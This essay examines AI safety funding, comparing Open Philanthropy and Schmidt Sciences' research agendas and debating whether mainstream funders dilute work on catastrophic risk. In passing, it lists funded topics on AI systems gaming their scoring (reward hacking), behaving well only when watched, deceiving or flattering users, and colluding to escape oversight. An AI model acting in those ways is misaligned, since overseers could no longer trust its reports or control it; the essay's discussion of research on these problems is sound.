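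The call reached new institutions. Huan Sun, an associate professor at Ohio State University, won two grants, the first that anyone there had received from it, according to TDAI (2025), a data research institute at the university. Sun is also on Schmidt's list of awardees. An earlier call for benchmarks funded Kang, Narayanan and Narasimhan, and a $2.9 million project led by Percy Liang at Stanford, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Some effective altruists point out that much of Open Philanthropy's technical funding goes to people outside the community most worried about human extinction.

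Open Philanthropy was also willing to spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications. This suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money. If so, a second funder would mostly compete for the same researchers.

But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were "biased toward" those its own evaluators knew. A funder with different reviewers could support good proposals in other areas. Some academics may also be unwilling to take money linked to effective altruism, because of the suspicion Saphra describes. We can't tell how many from the grant records, which list only people who accepted. A survey could settle this by asking Schmidt's applicants whether they had considered applying to Open Philanthropy and what they would have worked on without a grant.

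### Would mainstream foundations choose better?

Foundations could also bring grantmaking skills that the field lacks. An EA Forum post argues that AI safety funders learned grantmaking from each other and missed what traditional philanthropy knows. Its evidence includes a mid-2025 check of staff profiles at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, which found essentially nobody working on AI safety who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The writer's advocacy group had closed after several of these funders turned it down, which is a reason for caution, but the rejection letters quoted as evidence contain no scores or benchmarks.

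The proposed remedy is a written scoring system. In some public funding for homelessness services, for example, a housing programme can earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it promised. Independent judges score qualities that are harder to count, and everyone can see the final ranking. Grantmakers could still overrule the scores, but they would have to explain why. Advocates think this would stop funders from favouring work they find familiar, for example by preferring research to lobbying.

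Grantmakers have objected to scoring projects because estimates of how much a project lowers the risk of catastrophe are too unreliable to be worth calculating, and because grantees would chase points. For example, if a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, advocacy groups could arrange lots of useless ones. Supporters of scoring answer that a funder can score the quality of the meetings too. One grantmaker doubted that any functioning fund has formal criteria, but many public and private funders publish theirs.

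A better defence is that AI safety funders are looking for rare successes. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its approach to venture capital, where a few winners make up for many failures. A scoring system that rewards projects for looking solid on every measure could reject the rare proposal that turns out to matter most.

In comments on related posts, some effective altruists suggested hiring experienced grantmakers from other fields, who already know how to judge a budget or manage a portfolio and could learn about AI on the job. Others replied that knowledge of AI safety matters more when grantmakers have to create projects as well as choose among them.

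Schmidt Sciences does not use the kind of scoring system the critics want, at least in public. For its main 2026 round, it listed six considerations: fit with its research agenda, scientific rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. It published no points or weights, and its staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal "holistically". This mainstream funder's approach is much like that of Open Philanthropy, the EA funder, which also published six considerations for its AI governance grants and used the same word.

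Schmidt gives applicants more guidance than the rejection letters did. It lists common reasons proposals fail, such as offering a new benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to. It also expects applicants to explain what they would learn if the project failed. According to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), it judges renewals against the goals in the team's own proposal, so grantees know the criteria in advance.

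The outside reviewers may be Schmidt's most useful addition, because most of the field's evaluators work at Coefficient Giving. But many of the academics best qualified to review safety proposals have had Open Philanthropy grants, so Schmidt would need to look beyond them for an independent second opinion.

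## Does writing for mainstream funders weaken the focus on catastrophic risk?

Some effective altruists worry about dilution, where researchers reframe their work to suit a funder and end up doing less about catastrophic risk. On this view, organisations that don't trust their EA funders to keep supporting them will do whatever they think will attract other money.

The worry is that funders favour certain ways of describing AI's dangers, applicants adapt their proposals to match, the adapted proposals change the research, and the changed research does less to prevent a catastrophe. It is justified only if all four steps happen. For example, a researcher who writes "reliability" on the application form but then runs the experiments they had already planned has not weakened the focus on catastrophic risk.

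### What Schmidt ruled out in 2024

Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), the draft research agenda for its AI safety programme, is the best evidence that a mainstream funder disfavoured catastrophic risk. Schmidt did not plan to fund "research into catastrophic risk". Its examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, self-proliferation (a model making and spreading copies of itself) and resource acquisition (a model gathering money or computing power).

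Schmidt also ruled out new methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning or ways to remove knowledge from a trained model. The other exclusions were red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), conventional formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), and research on ethics, policy and governance.

Schmidt gave reasons for leaving out several topics, but none for leaving out catastrophic risk. It considered red-teaming to be engineering, not basic science. The British agency ARIA was already planning to fund formal verification, and Schmidt and others would support policy research through separate grants.

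Most of the draft was about how to build tests whose results stay valid as models change. Schmidt also wanted to fund tests of weaknesses that kept language models out of industries like education and healthcare. Its examples included inaccuracy, hate speech, defamation, privacy breaches, persuasion and deception. An applicant who cared about catastrophic risk therefore had a reason to write about deception in general terms and not mention pathogens.

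Some effective altruists raising money for a small grantmaking fund complained that Schmidt's programme, though interesting, explicitly did not fund research into catastrophic risks. They cited this as evidence that few funders would pay for technical work on such risks, especially by early-career researchers outside universities. They described Schmidt's policy correctly, but they had an interest in finding a gap that their own fund could fill. Their complaint was narrower than the worry about dilution, because they feared that this research would go unfunded, not that Schmidt would change it.

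Schmidt's exclusions applied "at this point", and it intended to revisit them as the programme went on. Eric Schmidt had no general objection to the subject. His AI2050 programme had included "catastrophic risks" in its list of hard problems, according to the LessWrong post *Eric Schmidt’s new AI2050 Fund*. Researchers with an excluded project also had little need to disguise it for Schmidt, because by early 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for better tests of the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks.

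### What Schmidt then funded

Schmidt did not apply its exclusions strictly. It announced its first cohort five months after the draft, and its published project list includes "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", although the draft had explicitly excluded cybersecurity capabilities. At least six of the 27 titles mention a defence, guardrail or mitigation. One is "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations", and another describes a guardrail as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI". The draft had said that some work on new methods might emerge from research on testing, but these projects appear to have included it from the start.

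No title mentions hate speech or defamation. One mentions privacy, and another pairs deception with misinformation. Titles are weak evidence, since a project with an alarming title may study something ordinary. Still, if the draft had strongly pushed applicants towards everyday harms, more titles would probably mention them.

When the cohort was announced, Eric Schmidt warned that advanced AI systems might act "in ways that contradict human values and interests", according to Schmidt Sciences. This is close to misalignment, which the draft had not mentioned. A misaligned AI system reliably pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

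In its 2025 round on inference-time compute, Schmidt Sciences excluded catastrophic risk research only if it was unrelated to that subject, the same condition it set for research on how models are trained. It also invited "targeted interventions" to make models safer, reversing another of the 2024 exclusions after six months.

Several of the resulting projects address problems that matter a great deal if AI systems become hard to control. One is about preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Another is about whether people can make models much safer by monitoring their written reasoning. A third is about "Hawthorne effects", which are changes in a model's behaviour when it is watched. If models behave well only when watched, safety tests will miss how they behave the rest of the time.

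### What changed by 2026

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is a very different agenda from the two earlier documents. Its three aims are to characterise and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that work in new situations, and to oversee AI systems that outperform people or interact with one another. The table compares all three documents.

| Topic | 2024 draft | 2025 call | 2026 agenda |
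|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in general | Out of scope | Out, unless about inference-time compute | No general exclusion |
| Tests for CBRN capabilities or self-proliferation | Out of scope | Out, unless about inference-time compute | Out if they need security clearance or dangerous materials |
| New methods for making models safer | Out of scope | In scope | In scope, except safeguards such as filters |
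| Automated red-teaming | Out of scope | Not listed | Out, unless it advances basic science |
| Policy and governance | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Misalignment | Not listed | Appears in an example | Main theme |
| Oversight of AI that outperforms people | Not listed | Appears in an example | One of three aims |
| Hate speech and defamation | Priority | Not listed | Not listed |

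The part on oversight shows how far Schmidt moved. Once an AI system outperforms its supervisors, they can no longer judge its work directly. Schmidt wants researchers to test possible solutions, such as splitting a hard task into pieces that people can check, or having models debate each other in front of a weaker judge. It also wants to know when these methods fail, such as when the system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. It also asks about models that collude to escape oversight, and whether "goals" is the right word for what drives a model's behaviour.

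The agenda nevertheless ends with nine exclusions, some of which matter for catastrophic risk. Schmidt will not fund tests that require security clearance or dangerous materials if they directly measure CBRN capabilities or a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. This exclusion is much narrower than the 2024 one and has an obvious practical reason, since few universities could do such work. Schmidt also excludes safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which developers use to stop people from getting help with weapons.

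Schmidt has moved mostly towards one kind of catastrophic risk. It now welcomes research on AI systems that escape human control, but work on stopping terrorists from misusing a model still fits less easily. Research on everyday harms, including work on fairness and bias, is now out of scope unless it helps answer the agenda's questions.

Schmidt also excludes projects that only study interpretability, because it has a separate call for those. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* defines deception to include a model tampering with evidence, but also flattering its user or sounding too confident. An applicant could propose to study only flattery and still be within scope. Dilution is easier in a broad programme like this one than in one that excludes a subject outright, because researchers can keep the general topic and choose a milder version of it.

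### A safer-sounding name

The programme's name changed in the opposite direction, from "safety" to "trustworthy AI". That phrase often covers fairness, privacy and transparency, so someone who saw only the names might conclude that Schmidt was moving away from the most serious risks.

The vocabulary is milder as well. The word "catastrophic" appears in the 2024 draft only where Schmidt excludes the subject, and it does not appear in the 2026 agenda. Schmidt now justifies research on misalignment by pointing to flattery and deception in models that people already use, and to the benefits of AI that society can rely on. Yet the 2026 agenda contains far more research relevant to catastrophic risk than the 2024 draft did, so a word count would wrongly suggest that the focus had weakened.

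### Why did Schmidt change its scope?

Schmidt may have planned part of the change. In 2024 it expected methods for reducing risks to become relevant "in later stages of the program", and it had promised to revisit the whole list.

Better models are another likely cause. According to the 2026 agenda, most research on overseeing superhuman systems had been theoretical, but models had become capable enough for real experiments. Misaligned behaviour had also appeared in deployed products. A science funder that wanted testable questions had many more to choose from in 2026 than in 2024. Academics had also come to respect the subject more, which made it less risky for a foundation to support.

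Experts from universities, companies and non-profits also informed Schmidt's 2026 agenda, and many of the papers it cites come from people who have long worked on misalignment. When Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, it quoted its grantee Zico Kolter, who sits on the project's advisory board, on the need to prevent AI actions "that pose a risk to our collective security". Schmidt's partners also influenced the joint call on multi-agent safety. Three papers inspired the call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and all three came from organisations running it with Schmidt.

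Better models cannot fully explain Schmidt's wider scope, because MacArthur and its partners in Humanity AI saw the same progress and chose other priorities. Schmidt's technical programme, staff who followed the field and grantees who worked in it probably explain much of the difference. If so, Schmidt's present scope depends on a few people, and Michael Belinsky's successor could narrow it again.

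Schmidt has also recruited inside the AI safety community, advertising its 2026 call on LessWrong in *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*. So the field may influence the funder at least as much as the funder influences the field.

### Do researchers change their work?

These documents show what Schmidt was willing to fund, but not how applicants changed their plans, who decided not to apply, or what the grantees would have done with another funder's money. The evidence for the later steps of the argument is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the first.

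In 2026 funders mostly pressed applicants to explain how their work reduces serious risk. Schmidt Sciences told them it would consider whether there was "a plausible argument" that a project would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier (the most advanced) AI systems. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes two scenarios that worried the funder, one about AI agents near human level and one about superintelligence, and similarly warns applicants that they may have to connect their proposals to these scenarios. Researchers also adapt their language for EA funders, who give them a reason to exaggerate their work's connection to catastrophe.

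The two funders also ask for much of the same research, including work on models that trick their human overseers, studies of whether people can trust a model's written reasoning, and tests of safety measures against models that try to defeat them. A researcher could propose nearly the same experiment to both and rewrite only the introduction. Daniel Kang's two grants for benchmarks that measure hacking suggest that this happens, even though Schmidt's draft had excluded cybersecurity capabilities.

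A researcher's work would probably change more where their interests overlap only slightly with the funder's. For instance, an alignment researcher who wanted one of Sloan's fellowships would have had to choose a scientific application and might have spent much of the project on it. A policy group that applied to Humanity AI might have to write about jobs or civil rights, then hire people who know those subjects.

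Users of the EA Forum and LessWrong rarely discuss such cases publicly. They have argued at length about Open Philanthropy, but hardly at all about how to frame proposals for MacArthur or Sloan. Even Schmidt has attracted little debate. *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (Gajarawala, 2025) announced the second round on LessWrong and received no comments. This may only mean that few forum users apply to these foundations.

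Research that changes to suit mainstream funders may still help reduce catastrophic risk. The 2024 draft included the question of how to tell whether a model has already seen a test's questions during training. Solving that problem would make tests for biological weapons knowledge more reliable, even if the researcher had never studied weapons. But research on hate speech filters would probably help much less with a model that resists being shut down.

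Whether a diluted project is a loss also depends on what the researcher would have done instead. Suppose a typical Schmidt project does a fraction *d* as much about catastrophic risk as an undiluted project, meaning one designed for that purpose, and a share *p* of the grantees would otherwise have done undiluted projects. If the rest would have worked on something irrelevant, 100 grants produce the equivalent of 100*d* undiluted projects and displace 100*p* of them. The programme helps whenever *d* is greater than *p*. For example, if its projects are 40% as useful as undiluted ones, it helps as long as fewer than 40% of the grantees gave up undiluted work.

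Nobody has measured either number. Many of Schmidt's best-known grantees already had money from Open Philanthropy, which might suggest a high *p*, but some of them may have done both projects. A better test would compare the proposals the same researchers sent to different funders, both with each other and with the papers they published. Schmidt and Coefficient Giving could do this with the applications they already hold.

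### Open Philanthropy's grantees

Critics have accused groups funded by Open Philanthropy of much the same thing. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a widely read EA Forum essay from May 2025, argues that AI safety organisations founded by effective altruists have been working on more mundane questions to gain credibility and influence, which they plan to use against extinction risk later. The essay warns that people who present themselves this way for long enough will forget that it was a strategy.

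The essay's main example is BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports. BlueDot's summary reading on the risks of AI covered topics such as discrimination, copyright and worker exploitation before it reached what the author considered the real risks. The author had also met impressive graduates of the course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. These are anecdotes, and the author did not think the field had reached a crisis, but they suggest that BlueDot softened its message even while EA money funded it.

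The discussion that followed was about whether the funder was to blame. The critic thought that perhaps 200 people in the world had enough context and competence that Open Philanthropy would enthusiastically back them to lead this work. In the critic's view, these people could safely be 20 or 30% more explicit about the risks they cared about, and should accept slower growth if necessary. Others replied that most non-profit leaders feel insecure about money because they are always hoping to expand or afraid of having to fire someone. Incentives also work in less deliberate ways. People come to believe what is convenient, boards choose leaders who suit the funding situation, and those who disagree get frustrated and leave.

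Another participant was surprised by the accusation, since Open Philanthropy seemed to care mainly about extinction and similar catastrophes. The critic agreed that the funder and its grantees shared that concern, but said both played it down to win status and allies, each taking cues from the other. This differs from the fear about Schmidt or MacArthur, because Open Philanthropy wants the work on catastrophic risk and the pressure comes from the wider audience that it and its grantees are trying to reach.

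One commenter on the essay described three ways this could go wrong. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never use it. Its values might shift gradually as it hires people for their connections and its most committed staff leave. Or its members might keep seeking status as before, but among people who don't admire work on extinction risk. The commenter guessed that the last was the most common, and it could happen with any donor.

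Some grantmakers have defended cautious language, saying it may be honest. They point out that a person can privately expect superintelligence built under current conditions to kill or disempower everyone, yet hold a more moderate view after giving weight to people who disagree. These grantmakers see a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, so they also want people who are more confident of disaster to argue loudly and repeatedly. But they think public argument has limited effect while the evidence remains unclear. They credit the most concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and AI companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who worked mostly out of sight for years.

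Those examples are fair evidence that quiet work can be serious, though company policies are weaker evidence now that Anthropic has dropped some of its core commitments. But they don't address the harsher critics' complaint that people in and around Open Philanthropy habitually try to sound reassuringly mundane. These critics worry more about what the public hears than about what researchers do. A researcher can study misalignment full-time under a bland title, but government officials who read only the title won't learn how serious the researcher thinks the danger is.

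If this kind of softening wastes even a small part of Coefficient Giving's money, that matters more than anything Schmidt does, because Coefficient Giving expects to give about fifty times as much as Schmidt to AI safety in 2026. Wasting 2% of its grants would be about as large a loss to the field as all of Schmidt's projects turning out to be useless.
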